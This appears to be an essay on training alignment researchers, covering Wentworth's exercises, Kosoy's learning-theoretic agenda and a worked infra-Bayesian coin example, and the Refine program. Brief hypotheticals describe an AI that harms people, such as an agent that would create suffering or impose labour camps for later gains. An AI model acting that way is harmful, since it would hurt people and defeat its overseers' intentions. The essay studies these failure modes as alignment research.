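| 4 | Theory | Defining "boundaries"; finding unfamiliar examples of familiar concepts; the conjecture workshop |
| 5 | Strategy | A second game tree; evidence from real-world analogies; inventing measuring tools; writing down everything one knows about alignment |
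| 6 | Plans | Questions about which problems matter most; forming groups; presenting plans; questions for Wentworth |

The alignment game tree is an exercise that treats alignment as a game between humanity and nature. One member of a small group lists as many proposals for aligning AI as possible in a shared document. The others write objections under each one, the first person tries to fix the problems, and the others object to the fixes. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), Wentworth guesses that about 75 per cent of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training one AI to help align another. A typical branch might therefore start with a proposal for an AI that points out the flaws in another AI's plans. An objector replies that the critic may have bad goals too. The proposer suggests inspecting the critic's internal workings, and the objector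 asks how anyone would recognise a goal there.

When the tree gets too big to manage, trainees look for the objections that keep coming up. Wentworth calls these taut constraints and thinks they mark the core problems. In the fifth week, trainees built another tree after reading more about the obstacles that experienced researchers had described. About fifteen people in the summer group wrote theirs as one enormous nested list. Wentworth found this "delightfully chaotic", but many participants complained they could not manage it.

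Wentworth's reason for the exercise is that most newcomers waste years on dead ends and minor subproblems. Wentworth, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant started from very different places and, in Wentworth's view, all ended up working on ontology identification. This is roughly the problem of finding what in an AI's model of the world corresponds to the things people think and care about. Christiano spent years on other approaches, then reached this problem within months of adopting a similar routine of proposing and breaking ideas. Wentworth hoped the game tree would lead newcomers to such problems sooner.

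In the hypercomputer exercise, trainees imagine a USB stick that finishes any program within microseconds, however many steps it takes. They choose a task and start writing a program to do it. One task is to take a complete low-level description of a bacterium and return the goals or model of the world that it implies. Another is to find the structures in a neural network that represent human concepts and say which concept each one represents. Trainees may leave blank any function they do not know how to write, but they should work out its inputs and outputs.

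With unlimited computing power, the obstacles that remain are mostly conceptual. A trainee who picks the bacterium can simulate every molecule and still not know what to write next, because the program needs a function that turns a simulation into a goal. The trainee has to decide what kind of object that function should return. One answer would be a list of preferred chemical states, and the trainee could then ask whether that list still makes sense when the bacterium is somewhere it has never been. Wentworth wanted the programs to work reliably far outside familiar conditions.

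The prototypical-example drill is simpler and would suit students in almost any technical subject. A trainee reads the abstract of a paper from an unfamiliar field, stops after each sentence, and gives a concrete example of what it might mean. A partner complains whenever the example is too vague. In Wentworth's experience, "approximately 100% of people" do not complain enough. The idea comes from the physicist Richard Feynman. As mathematicians told him the conditions of a theorem, he imagined an object that met them, then checked the conclusion against that object.

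The later group began with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous function from a closed disk to itself leaves at least one point in place. Trainees had to think of such functions and find a fixed point of each. For example, rotating the disk leaves its centre in place. They then did the same for more general versions of the theorem before moving on to abstracts of machine learning papers.

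The conjecture workshop uses examples to do something harder, which is to turn an intuition into a mathematical claim. One person has the intuition and a partner, the facilitator, helps to get it into words. Wentworth's illustration is about planning a party:

1. The speaker tells a concrete story. A host wants ten people, who could all be doing many different things on a particular night, to be in one room.
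2. The speaker makes a concrete claim. The invitations must all give the same time and place, and if half of them differ, the party fails.
3. The speaker generalises. To steer part of the world into a small set of possible states, a system's actions must consistently "point in the same direction".
4. The speaker makes this formal. Let P′ be a probability distribution over states in which the party happens. Many of the host's actions must then select outcomes that score near the top on E[log P′(X)], the expected logarithm of the probability that P′ gives to the resulting state X.
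5. Both people "wiggle" the example to see what can change. The host could move the party to another night if all ten invitations moved with it. If the formula did not allow for this, the speaker should look for a more general one.

During the first two steps, the facilitator keeps asking for physical examples. At the third, the facilitator has the speaker repeat the claim slowly, names each important thing in it, and asks what type of thing it is. The facilitator must not suggest an answer or argue about whether the idea is right. Wentworth thinks that vague ideas are easily lost, and that a helpful partner can replace one with a different idea without either person noticing. Shimi had a similar worry about specialist mentors, but Refine's mentor questioned an idea's relevance and failings, while Wentworth's facilitator waits until the idea is clear enough to judge.

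### Three people and "bits of search"

The summer participants worked in teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator". Eli Tyre coined the term by combining "distiller" (someone who writes clear explanations of other people's work) and "facilitator". Both jobs depend on keeping one's mental picture in line with someone else's, so Wentworth gave them to the same person.

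The reasoning behind the other two roles starts from the fact that there are many possible theories and only a tiny fraction are true or useful, so a researcher needs information to narrow them down. One bit of information can halve the number of candidates, so choosing one theory out of a million takes about twenty bits. Wentworth phrases the general question as "where do we get our bits from?"

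Experiments can supply many bits, but without a theory, a researcher has too many possibilities to test. A system with only thirty on–off switches has more than a billion settings, too many to try. With a good theory, the experimenter knows which few features to look at. Wentworth's example is the transistor. According to the writer Jason Crawford, it came from several rounds in which researchers noticed strange behaviour in semiconductors, explained it, built a device based on the explanation, and saw the device behave in a new, unexpected way. People who are good at both theory and experiment are rare, so Wentworth paired a theorist with an experimenter.

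Wentworth applied the same reasoning to experiments. A test that only shows whether a hypothesis is true yields at most one bit of information, so Wentworth wanted trainees to find ways of looking at a system that would answer the original question and might also reveal things they had not thought to ask about. In a neural network, for example, they could examine the directions in which a large matrix has its strongest effects.

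Wentworth also used teams of three because he had the impression that at most three people can actively work on one thing together. A fourth person usually adds nothing, and groups of five tend to split. Each member's role was to make sure that their kind of work got done, but Wentworth encouraged everyone to do some of everything so that they understood one another's work.

This account of how small teams might work is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Part of it rests on an idea attributed to Nate Soares, that developing a vague concept into a proof involves at most two people, with the second only facilitating. Wentworth had not checked whether Soares would endorse this version, and did not compare these teams with any others. Experimentalists were the easiest of the three to recruit because their skills show up on a CV. Theorists were the hardest to recognise, especially since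 most of them are not good at explaining things, so admissions decisions may be hardest for a program that needs theorists most.

### What trainees could and could not do

Rohan was very positive about the six weeks overall and most wanted to repeat the exercises in theory, writing and planning. Rohan found the exercise on defining boundaries useful and fun. The concept came from an essay by Andrew Critch, who thought utility theory lacked a good account of the line between an agent and its surroundings. Trainees had about ten minutes to write a mathematical definition that assumed as little as possible. They then tried to repair one group's version, defined power and control, and asked what would go wrong if an AI relied on their definition. Rohan had never thought of trying this and was surprised at how easily interesting ideas came. None of the trainees believed they had found the right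 definition.

The week of experiments went much worse. Trainees taught a network to recognise handwritten digits, then computed the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a large matrix that describes how the network's errors change as its parameters change. Two days later they were supposed to work out what they had been measuring by running more experiments and plotting the results. Rohan and some of the others did not get far on either day. Wentworth later recorded lectures on applied linear algebra that covered some of what they lacked, but too late for that group.

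Other exercises failed for lack of material to work with. Rohan could not think of a concrete way to start on any of the hypercomputer programs, and so never reached the obstacles that the exercise was meant to reveal. The attempt to invent a measuring tool for alignment, comparable to the microscope in biology, produced little without more examples from the history of science. Rohan could not find good real-world analogies for some proposals, but the search worked for others. Jury trials, for instance, resemble a scheme in which two AIs debate before a judge, and Wentworth takes the mistakes in those trials as a bad sign for the scheme. Building a game tree quickly also requires already knowing the existing proposals and their weaknesses.

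These difficulties complicate the idea of teaching method first and subject matter later. Looking at a system instead of testing one hypothesis is a general skill, but a trainee who cannot interpret an eigenvector cannot practise it on a neural network. Wentworth recognised the gap and estimated that training people with skills like Wentworth's own would take about a year instead of three weeks. The two largest missing pieces were broad technical knowledge and practice on very hard problems. Wentworth had spent at least a month on each of several notorious problems, including the Collatz conjecture and fast methods for factoring whole numbers. Wentworth thought it essential to aim at a full solution, because a person who only hopes to "make progress" can avoid looking for a deep insight.

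The conjecture workshop was the only one that Wentworth thought had a flawed design rather than too little time. A conjecture needs one set of properties to assume and another that is supposed to follow. Many trainees formalized an intuitive concept and stopped there, so they had a definition but nothing to prove. In the party example, the assumption is that the host gets everyone into the room, and the consequence is that the host's actions must be consistent. Defining "consistent actions" is difficult, but it does not by itself produce a conjecture. Wentworth had selected earlier groups differently, and they had needed other kinds of help, but the instructions had not been adjusted for this group. Rohan enjoyed the session but could not quickly think of a suitable claim and used one that "didn't really make sense".

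This failure matters most for the comparison with apprenticeship. A mentor who hands a trainee an open problem supplies both halves of the conjecture, because the agenda already has the definitions and the mentor can say what should follow from them. Wentworth's trainees had to invent both in about an hour. They could have learned the missing habit by working through a few theorems from the natural abstractions agenda, which separate assumptions from conclusions very clearly. However, the program had deliberately kept that agenda in the background.

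Wentworth had "no idea" how often people should repeat the exercises, or whether the skills last at all. Wentworth's tentative impression after the summer was that a few weeks of training had saved the median participant about three years, because their project ideas resembled those of people with three more years in the field. This estimate rests on Wentworth's own judgement of how good the ideas seemed.

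### Whose taste the exercises teach

Several of the prompts seem to be problems from the natural abstractions agenda, presented without its name. The hypercomputer exercise uses a bacterium, the case that got Wentworth interested in agents. Another prompt is about finding human concepts in a neural network, which is one of the main applications hoped for from the agenda. A third requires a program that can agree with a copy of itself, trained on different data, on an object that neither can see directly. This is close to Alice and Bob's problem.

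In the summer, trainees also had to write down everything they could about systems that arise from selection, such as evolved organisms and trained networks. Wentworth already had a research program on this, called selection theorems, and his suggested starting points included modularity and natural abstractions.

Some of the overlap is less significant than it looks. Wentworth told people in other fields to choose a different subject for the written list, and by the end of the year the prompt covered everything the trainee knew about alignment or agency. The work on boundaries started from Critch's essay. One could run the prototypical-example drill or the conjecture workshop just as well on a theorem in infra-Bayesianism, and none of these exercises requires believing the natural abstraction hypothesis.

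Judging which problems are worth a career is harder to separate from the founder's own agenda. *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, which Wentworth wrote after giving feedback on the summer group's plans, tells researchers to attack the hard parts of alignment directly. It advises them to begin with an intuitive story, find the right formal version of it, let the basic concepts emerge from the research instead of assuming them, and look inside a system as well as at its behaviour. Most of this advice is general, but Wentworth also says that the hard parts are mostly understanding agency better and understanding what goes on inside AI systems. A trainee who follows the advice closely will end up doing research close to Wentworth's, even without learning any of its theorems.

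In the comments, Adam Shimi objected to one of the principles, arguing that a concept does not always have one right formal version and that researchers can grow attached to a neat definition and stop noticing what it leaves out. Wentworth answered that when no right version exists, the concept was usually confused to begin with. The natural abstractions agenda depends on something like this belief, since its researchers expect to find precise mathematics behind ordinary concepts. Kosoy could accept the belief for agents and still doubt it for most other things. So teaching even an ordinary instruction like "make it formal" can also mean teaching a view about what the world is like.

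The game tree depends on similar judgements. Evan Hubinger, another MATS mentor, replied to Wentworth that training AIs to help with alignment was neither crazy nor a bad idea. He complained that newcomers treated it as a solution when it was really a whole field of research. A group led by Hubinger might therefore keep open a branch that Wentworth's trainees would close, and find different problems recurring at the bottom of the tree. The fact that three researchers arrived at the same problem independently is some evidence for Wentworth, but he chose the three examples and judged that their problems were essentially the same.

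Other readers worried more directly about the mentor's influence. Radford Neal suggested that the important discovery might be a flaw in the standard reason for dismissing some idea, and that a newcomer is less likely to question that reason after hearing it repeatedly from a respected mentor than after reading it in a paper. In reply, Wentworth reported giving trainees very little feedback on the substance of their ideas, so that they would not get used to deferring. They were supposed to find the flaws in their own plans, mostly with other trainees.

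The main exception was an exercise called "training a shoulder John", in which participants received intensive feedback for a few days and learned to predict what Wentworth would say about an idea. They did something similar for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Jan Kulveit thought that too many people in alignment already had a mental model of Yudkowsky and had ended up thinking in a crude version of his terms. Wentworth had chosen the exercise's name to keep the imagined adviser separate from the trainee's own views, and reported that one participant, on hearing an objection, would reply that "my John model" had already made it. That participant could evidently predict Wentworth and still disagree with him. Wentworth admitted that this is only indirect evidence that the participant was thinking in different terms, since two people can disagree about an answer while sharing all the same assumptions about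 the question.

Wentworth suggests measuring progress by how often people switch projects, on the theory that they switch because their understanding has changed. This measure has the same weakness, because people will switch whether they are thinking for themselves or gradually adopting their teacher's opinions.

"Disguised apprenticeship" is too strong a description of the program as a whole. An apprentice in natural abstractions would have learned its definitions and tried to prove new results, and Wentworth's trainees mostly did neither. But they could easily absorb a sense of which problems are central and what a good answer looks like, which are ontological commitments as Shimi uses the term. These commitments may even be harder to resist here than in an open apprenticeship. Kosoy's scholars know that they are learning one person's framework, whereas someone who has been through the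 game tree may believe that agency and ontology identification follow from the problem itself. Wentworth might reply that they do. A trainee could test this by building another tree with people who think Wentworth is wrong.

The training also had a practical weakness, because it took up the time of Wentworth, who thought research was a better use of it. Fast experiment design, for example, depended heavily on Wentworth telling groups whether their ideas looked at the system or just answered a question. When a reader suggested in September 2022 that improving the training might be worth more than Wentworth's research, Wentworth disagreed, arguing that the field cannot grow much without a paradigm and that finding one is a technical problem. Wentworth hoped to hand most of the teaching to others. SERI MATS still listed Wentworth as a mentor for summer 2023, but the final MATS list for the following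 winter did not include Wentworth.

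## The case for apprenticeship in one agenda

Vanessa Kosoy openly recruits newcomers to her own agenda, the learning-theoretic agenda (LTA). Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, called it "our last best chance for solving the technical alignment problem". Even if governments slow AI development, researchers will still have to use the extra time to solve the technical problem. According to Kosoy, the LTA has many "shovel-ready" directions that people could pursue in parallel, but too few people to do so. She told mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists who could contribute that working on it was probably the most important thing they could do. She also values some other agendas, but mostly as things to combine with the LTA.

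### Why Kosoy wants more theorists

Kosoy explained the reasoning behind this in an interview with Will Petillo. Human values are a very narrow target because they resulted from many accidents of evolution. Trial and error can produce highly capable agents before anyone understands them, as evolution did, but nothing similar draws those agents towards human values. Building an AI that is too weak to do harm is not enough, since somebody else could still build a dangerous one. Kosoy thinks people will need aligned systems strong enough to defend against the dangerous ones, and that the aligned systems will have to plan far beyond anything they could learn by imitating humans.

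Kosoy does not trust experiments on existing systems to show how later systems will behave, because a trend may hold for a while and then break, or developers may switch to a different kind of algorithm. Kosoy compares relying on such trends to looking one step ahead and missing a cliff three steps away. A theory could indicate where a trend should break. Theorists can start work on one now because algorithms are mathematical objects, which they can study before anyone builds them. Kosoy hopes for something like cryptography, where people trust certain unproved conjectures because the evidence for them is very strong.

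Most of this supports alignment theory in general, so Wentworth could use it too. But the LTA has a different starting point. Kosoy begins with classical reinforcement learning theory and with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect agent. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible description of its world, gives more weight to short programs, and acts to get the most reward on average. No computer could run it, and it assumes that the world is simpler than the agent, which is false when the world contains another agent of the same kind. Kosoy wants to supply what such models lack, piece by piece. Each piece is a fairly separate problem with a known starting point, which helps explain how she can offer newcomers so many projects at once.

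Kosoy told Petillo that the main bottleneck was the number of people working on theory. She would like experimenters to work closely with theorists, and has plans for an experimental group of her own, but thinks they first need more theory to work with. At the time, she expected AI that could threaten humanity's existence to be several decades away. If it comes much sooner, new theorists will have less time to do useful research after their training, whichever program trains them.

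### What a newcomer can learn only from a researcher

Kosoy's argument works only for people who believe in her agenda. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made a more general case for apprenticeship in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He argued that skilled people usually follow rules they cannot state. Cyclists, for example, keep their balance by steering into a fall, along a curve that depends on their speed, but few could explain this, and telling a beginner the rule would hardly help. Polanyi thought research was a skill of this kind, which newcomers learn by working beside someone who has it and copying them, including habits they have never noticed. He had seen a factory in Hungary import a machine for blowing light bulbs and fail for a year to make a single flawless bulb, although an identical machine worked well in Germany.

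Infra-Bayesianism has been hard to learn from written sources. Diffractor and Kosoy began setting out the theory in 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, but they now advise beginners to read an introduction by Brittany Gelb instead. By early 2023, Kosoy thought only three people fully understood the original sequence. That March, Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory, according to *Infra-Bayesianism*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject.

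This supports Polanyi less than it seems to, because some of the difficulty came from bad exposition. Diffractor and Kosoy admit that the notation is obsolete and that they did not write the sequence for teaching, and a good textbook can fix both problems. A textbook is less likely to teach someone which of several reasonable definitions to try, or when to abandon a proof. Polanyi also accepted that learning this way has the drawback that apprentices must trust the master's way of doing things before they can judge it.

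Thomas Kuhn described something similar in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and its 1969 postscript. Physics students can recite Newton's laws long before they can apply them. They learn to apply them by solving standard problems until they can see how a new problem resembles one they have already solved. Kuhn called these solved problems exemplars, and thought scientists extend their fields in the same way. Galileo saw that a ball rolling down one slope and up another resembles a pendulum. Christiaan Huygens then worked out how a solid body swings by treating it as many of Galileo's simple pendulums joined.

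However, Kuhn was describing fields that already have a paradigm. A physics student who copies the exemplars learns methods that other physicists accept, while an apprentice in alignment theory learns the exemplars of one school, which other schools may consider irrelevant. In Kuhn's account of optics before Newton, several schools each rebuilt the subject from its foundations, and each explained its own favourite phenomena well. A student trained in one of those schools would have become competent in its methods but could still have been wrong about light.

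Kosoy could answer that, in Kuhn's account, a field usually gets its first paradigm when one of its early schools wins, so somebody has to develop a school far enough for it to win. That justifies recruiting people into an agenda, but it doesn't show a newcomer which school will win.

The LTA borrows many of its exemplars from learning theory, a field that has a paradigm. Learning theorists agree on what a bandit problem is (a repeated choice among options whose payoffs are unknown) and on what counts as a good result about one. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, extends the standard algorithms for these problems. An apprentice in the LTA therefore learns methods that learning theorists would recognise, although they have no settled view on whether the resulting theorems help with alignment.

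### The plan for 2025

Kosoy planned a three-month program for the summer of 2025, but it did not run because it lacked funding. She expected to accept two to four people. The typical applicant would be a PhD student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science. Applicants did not need official credentials, but they did need a strong background in mathematics and experience proving non-trivial original theorems. She planned to send them a test of several mathematical problems in April. MATS also asks applicants to Kosoy's stream for experience turning a vague description of a problem into a rigorous one.

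Participants would receive a stipend and learn the agenda from its reading list and recorded lectures. They would have weekly video calls with Kosoy, who would do most of the mentoring and answer written questions between calls. Everyone would meet for two weeks in June at a workshop in Israel or Europe.

Each participant would choose a project from Kosoy's list and work alone or in a group. After a reader asked to see the list before applying, Kosoy added nine examples, including "metacognitive agents" and "learnability of credal set decision rules". A typical project would take an existing idea in the agenda, explain it in more detail or more rigorously than before, and perhaps prove some basic results that later work would need.

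These are modest tasks for people who can already prove theorems, but they would give participants a lot of practice at formalising vague ideas, a general research skill that Wentworth tried to teach directly. Participants would get little practice at deciding which ideas are worth formalising, because Kosoy would have mostly decided that when she wrote the list.

### One choice under infra-Bayesianism

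In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a response to non-realizability, where the true environment is not among a learner's hypotheses. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to a list of possible environments and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that no learner can include every possible environment in its list.

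The problem is worse when the environment contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who play a game without knowing each other's strategies. Each assumes that the other's strategy is on some list. But a strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on it, and if Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is wrong. An AI that deals with people and other AIs would often be in Bob's position.

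An infra-Bayesian hypothesis leaves part of the environment unspecified. It is a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and the agent judges each action by the worst result that any distribution in the set allows.

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. It can bet on heads or on tails, and a winning bet pays 10. It can also decline to bet and take 5.2. The average payoffs are:

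| Option | If heads has chance 0.3 | If heads has chance 0.45 | If heads has chance 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Bet on tails | 7 | 5.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Take the safe option | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

A Bayesian who considers every value between 0.3 and 0.6 equally likely uses the average, 0.45. Tails is then worth 5.5, so the Bayesian bets on tails. The infra-Bayesian compares the worst cases without weighting the values in the range. Tails could be worth as little as 4, so the infra-Bayesian takes the 5.2.

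A more cautious Bayesian, who put the chance of heads at exactly 0.5, would value each bet at 5 and also take the safe option. The two theories differ more clearly if the agent has to buy the bets. The infra-Bayesian would pay at most 3 for the bet on heads and at most 4 for the bet on tails, but up to 10 for both together, because one of them is certain to win. A Bayesian's values for the two bets always add up to 10, so no single probability could produce the infra-Bayesian's prices.

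In *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*, David Matolcsi, a former MATS scholar of Kosoy's, personifies the worst case as Murphy, a malevolent deity who controls the environment. When the agent bets on tails, Murphy sets the chance of heads to 0.6. He can choose a new chance for each toss and take the agent's earlier bets into account, but he can never go above 0.6. The hypothesis therefore remains true even if the coin has no fixed chance of heads.

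This can make the agent sound hopelessly pessimistic. Kosoy replies that the agent still has an ordinary prior over many hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. Suppose it also considers a narrower hypothesis, that the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.4. Under that hypothesis, tails is worth at least 6. If the agent gives the narrow hypothesis a probability of 0.7 and the wide one 0.3, it values tails at 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4, so it bets on tails after all.

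### Learning over many rounds

If the agent faces the same choice many times, it can find out which hypothesis to trust. Learning theorists measure its success by regret, the reward it loses through not knowing the truth at the start. Kosoy and Pathak define this for T rounds as

R = T × V* − E[total reward],

where V* is the best worst-case value available to someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what Murphy will do. In the coin example, V* is 5.2 if the wide hypothesis is true and 6 if the narrow one is. A learner that always plays safe would then lose 0.8 a round under the narrow hypothesis. One that always bets on tails could lose 1.2 a round under the wide one.

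A simple learner could bet on tails until its average winnings fell clearly below 6, which would be very unlikely under the narrow hypothesis, and then switch to the safe option for good. If the wide hypothesis were true, Murphy could hide this by keeping the chance of heads at 0.3. But the learner would then win 7 a round on average, more than the 5.2 that the wide hypothesis guarantees, so by this measure it would lose nothing by not knowing.

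Kosoy's thesis extends this approach to problems with infinitely many options, as long as the hypotheses have a suitable linear form. It gives an algorithm whose regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds. If one ignores constants and logarithms, the total regret over a million rounds is about 1,000, or 0.001 per round.

The thesis did not show that a computer could run such a learner in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak took up that question for a special case. Their simplest algorithm keeps a set of outcomes it considers possible for each option and chooses the option with the best worst case. It repeats this choice for a block of rounds to average out the noise, and enlarges the set if the average result falls outside it. With a million rounds, each block would last about 10,000 rounds, and the total regret would also be around 10,000. A more refined version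 lowers the regret to the √T rate and runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for any of them would give fast methods for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

The two papers illustrate what "shovel-ready" means. The thesis left a precise question open, and someone who knew learning theory could work on it without first deciding what alignment is. Kosoy and Pathak describe their result as a small step towards solving alignment.

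### What one scholar's project proved

Matolcsi came to Kosoy's stream with a background in pure mathematics and spent about three and a half months there in the winter of 2022–23. He compared what classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism can guarantee about a learner in an unfamiliar environment. The theorems came from Kosoy and earlier literature, but Matolcsi added his own examples to test the limits of the infra-Bayesian guarantees.

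The project includes a short proof that a learner can do well under all its hypotheses and still fail badly outside them. In each round, the agent chooses X, with a loss of 0, or Y, with a loss of 1, and then sees a 0 or a 1. Under all its hypotheses, the chance of seeing a 1 depends only on the choice it has just made. An absurd policy is to choose Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and to choose X forever once the pattern breaks. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the chance that the pattern has lasted k rounds is 1/2ᵏ. The expected total loss over infinitely many rounds is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and no other hypothesis makes it much higher. By the classical standard, this is an excellent policy. But if the real environment alternates between 0 and 1, the agent will choose Y forever.

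Adding more hypotheses does not eliminate the problem. A learner that also considers every environment with a finite number of hidden states, where no mistake is permanent, will recognise the alternating pattern. It may still fail on a sequence with a 1 at every position whose number is not divisible by a square larger than 1. That sequence follows a fixed rule, but it is extremely unlikely under all the learner's hypotheses.

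Infra-Bayesianism can rule out this failure with a single hypothesis that allows any sequence of observations. An agent that always chooses X incurs no loss, even if Murphy picks the sequence. The absurd policy could incur a loss of 1 in every round, so it no longer counts as low-regret.

Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees were still "pretty weak" and gave the example of a hot stove. An agent may have learned that the stove always burns its hand, but if something unexpectedly good happens elsewhere, the guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove again, because regret depends only on total reward. An agent that expects a reward of 5.2 a round and has been getting 7 can lose 1.8 a round and still meet the guarantee.

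Kosoy accepted that the guarantee allows this, but replied that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if doing so would help under some plausible hypothesis. She then proposed a stricter standard, realized that it made no sense, and suggested that an agent with enough hypotheses may sometimes have to touch the stove, because it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit. The exchange is useful evidence about apprenticeship because a newcomer, after a few months inside the agenda, had found a weakness precise enough for its founder to work on.

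### If the agenda is wrong

Matolcsi also published a less technical and mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism in February 2023. MATS links to it from the application page for Kosoy's stream. Its most basic objection is that real AI systems may be nothing like the idealised agents Kosoy studies. Matolcsi expected the first AIs able to defeat humanity to be about as capable as Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller combined, and also able to copy themselves. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind, but a better theory of ideal decisions would hardly have helped the British generals predict his movements or helped his schoolteacher raise him to be a peaceful citizen. Matolcsi expected powerful AI to be a similar mess of rules of thumb, only more alien.

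Kosoy thinks real agents will approximate the ideal well enough for the theory to give useful insights. In the interview with Petillo, she also hoped that researchers would either eventually understand deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and be able to connect that understanding to her theory, or build AI on principles they already understood. Neither had happened when Matolcsi wrote, and Matolcsi doubted that either would in time. More theorems about ideal agents cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how closely future systems will resemble those agents.

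The review's complaint about a lack of results is more dated. In early 2023, Matolcsi found many definitions and conjectures but hardly anything proved about infra-Bayesian agents that researchers could not also prove about AIXI. Kosoy has since published the thesis and the paper with Pathak. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), with Diffractor as first author, covers a much wider range of problems. According to its announcement, *New paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, it extends the most general known theory of regret in bandits and reinforcement learning to the infra-Bayesian case, though with slightly looser bounds.

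Traps are a harder problem for the agenda. A trap is an action with irreversible consequences, such as death. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses. Under one, choosing X in the first round leads to permanent success and any other choice leads to permanent failure. The other hypothesis reverses these outcomes, so no policy can do well under both. Results about regret mostly avoid such cases by assuming that a brief mistake never does much harm. This assumption is awkward for alignment, where people worry most about mistakes they cannot undo. Infra-Bayesianism was a response to a different problem, and in 2023 Kosoy had only undeveloped ideas about traps.

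Matolcsi was most critical of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a branch of the agenda in which agents describe the world from the outside and care about which computations the universe runs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview, uses it as the basis for a hypothetical way to make an AI learn and act on its user's values. In this mathematical framework, the agent cannot give any computation a negative value, a restriction Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. Matolcsi pointed out that such an agent would agree to create a hell in exchange for an ice cream, because the ice cream adds value and the torment subtracts none.

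Kosoy suggested that a finite universe might prevent this, because a hell would take up room that could have held something good. Matolcsi answered that the agent could still put everyone on Earth in labour camps if that let it fill more of the universe with happy computations later. He considered the framework a failure, and later showed that even ordinary infra-Bayesianism leads to the same principle under a fairly natural assumption. Kosoy agreed that this was the strongest objection to the framework and that every solution she knew of meant accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. She still thought it better to work out the mathematics than to argue informally. Marcus Ogren returned to the problem in April 2025 in the post *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*.

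Matolcsi's review did credit the theory with handling Newcomb's problem well. In this problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box and leave another containing $1,000. The predictor simulates the agent, so the agent cannot simulate the predictor, and the true environment lies outside the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy has shown that infra-Bayesian agents act optimally in such problems, except in some versions where the agent would have to plan for observations it believes can never occur.

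An apprentice keeps some useful skills even if the agenda turns out to be wrong. Someone who has learned to prove bounds on regret can use that skill elsewhere in machine learning theory. The mathematics specific to infra-Bayesian physicalism would be much harder to reuse, so much of the risk depends on which project the apprentice picks.

### One mentor and one way of seeing

Kosoy's apprentices depend heavily on her. In the 2025 plan, she would have set the test, written the list of projects and done most of the teaching. She also told applicants that outstanding participants would be prime candidates for later grants or positions that she hoped to create. A participant who came to doubt the agenda would therefore have had a financial reason to keep quiet. A stream with only one mentor also stops if that mentor gets ill or changes direction.

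Kosoy has reduced the dependence in several ways. She recorded lectures for one of her MATS cohorts and put them online. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes work from outside the agenda, such as Scott Garrabrant's on Cartesian frames and Sumio Watanabe's on the geometry of statistical learning. Kosoy is also a student. She wrote her thesis under the learning theorist Shai Shalev-Shwartz, and her LessWrong profile describes her as a PhD student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion, where her doctoral work is also her alignment research. Academic supervisors can catch mathematical errors, but they are less likely to challenge her judgement of what matters for alignment.

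Matolcsi is an obvious counterexample to the fear that apprentices permanently absorb a mentor's ontological commitments. He criticised infra-Bayesianism both on its own terms, with a result about the monotonicity principle, and from outside the agenda, with an argument involving Napoleon. Kosoy answered his questions throughout and thanked him for the detailed review. But he had spent only a few months on the agenda, and people who stay for years may find it harder to step back. Apprentices who no longer notice the agenda's assumptions are also unlikely to write reviews of them.

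Matolcsi did see a bias in how people come to the agenda. He had applied because he was a pure mathematician and this was the alignment agenda closest to his expertise, and he had met others who did the same. In retrospect, he felt he had been looking for problems to suit the only skills he had. He thought Kosoy was an exception and would have switched to programming or philosophy if she had thought it more useful. Her entrance requirements may strengthen the bias, because they select people with a strong reason to hope that alignment is a mathematical problem.

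He advised newcomers to read about the open problems first, choose one that seemed important and try to build their own framework for it before studying infra-Bayesianism. They would then understand its motivation better. He regretted not spending even a few weeks on this himself. He thought most people would not get far, but he saw a real chance of finding a framework that made progress easier.

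## Can people learn to start a new direction in a few months?

Refine gave five people three months to try building their own frameworks before settling into someone else's, roughly as Matolcsi recommended. Adam Shimi hoped they would become alignment researchers with "radically different agendas", like Wentworth, Christiano and Kosoy. A few weeks after the program ended, Shimi reported in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that none of the five had done so.

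### Refine's result

Two participants were pursuing research ideas of their own, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still working out an idea, and a fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, the work of recruiting, training and connecting researchers. The last felt unready to work on alignment directly and wanted to learn more first. Shimi concluded that the pilot had failed by its original measure.

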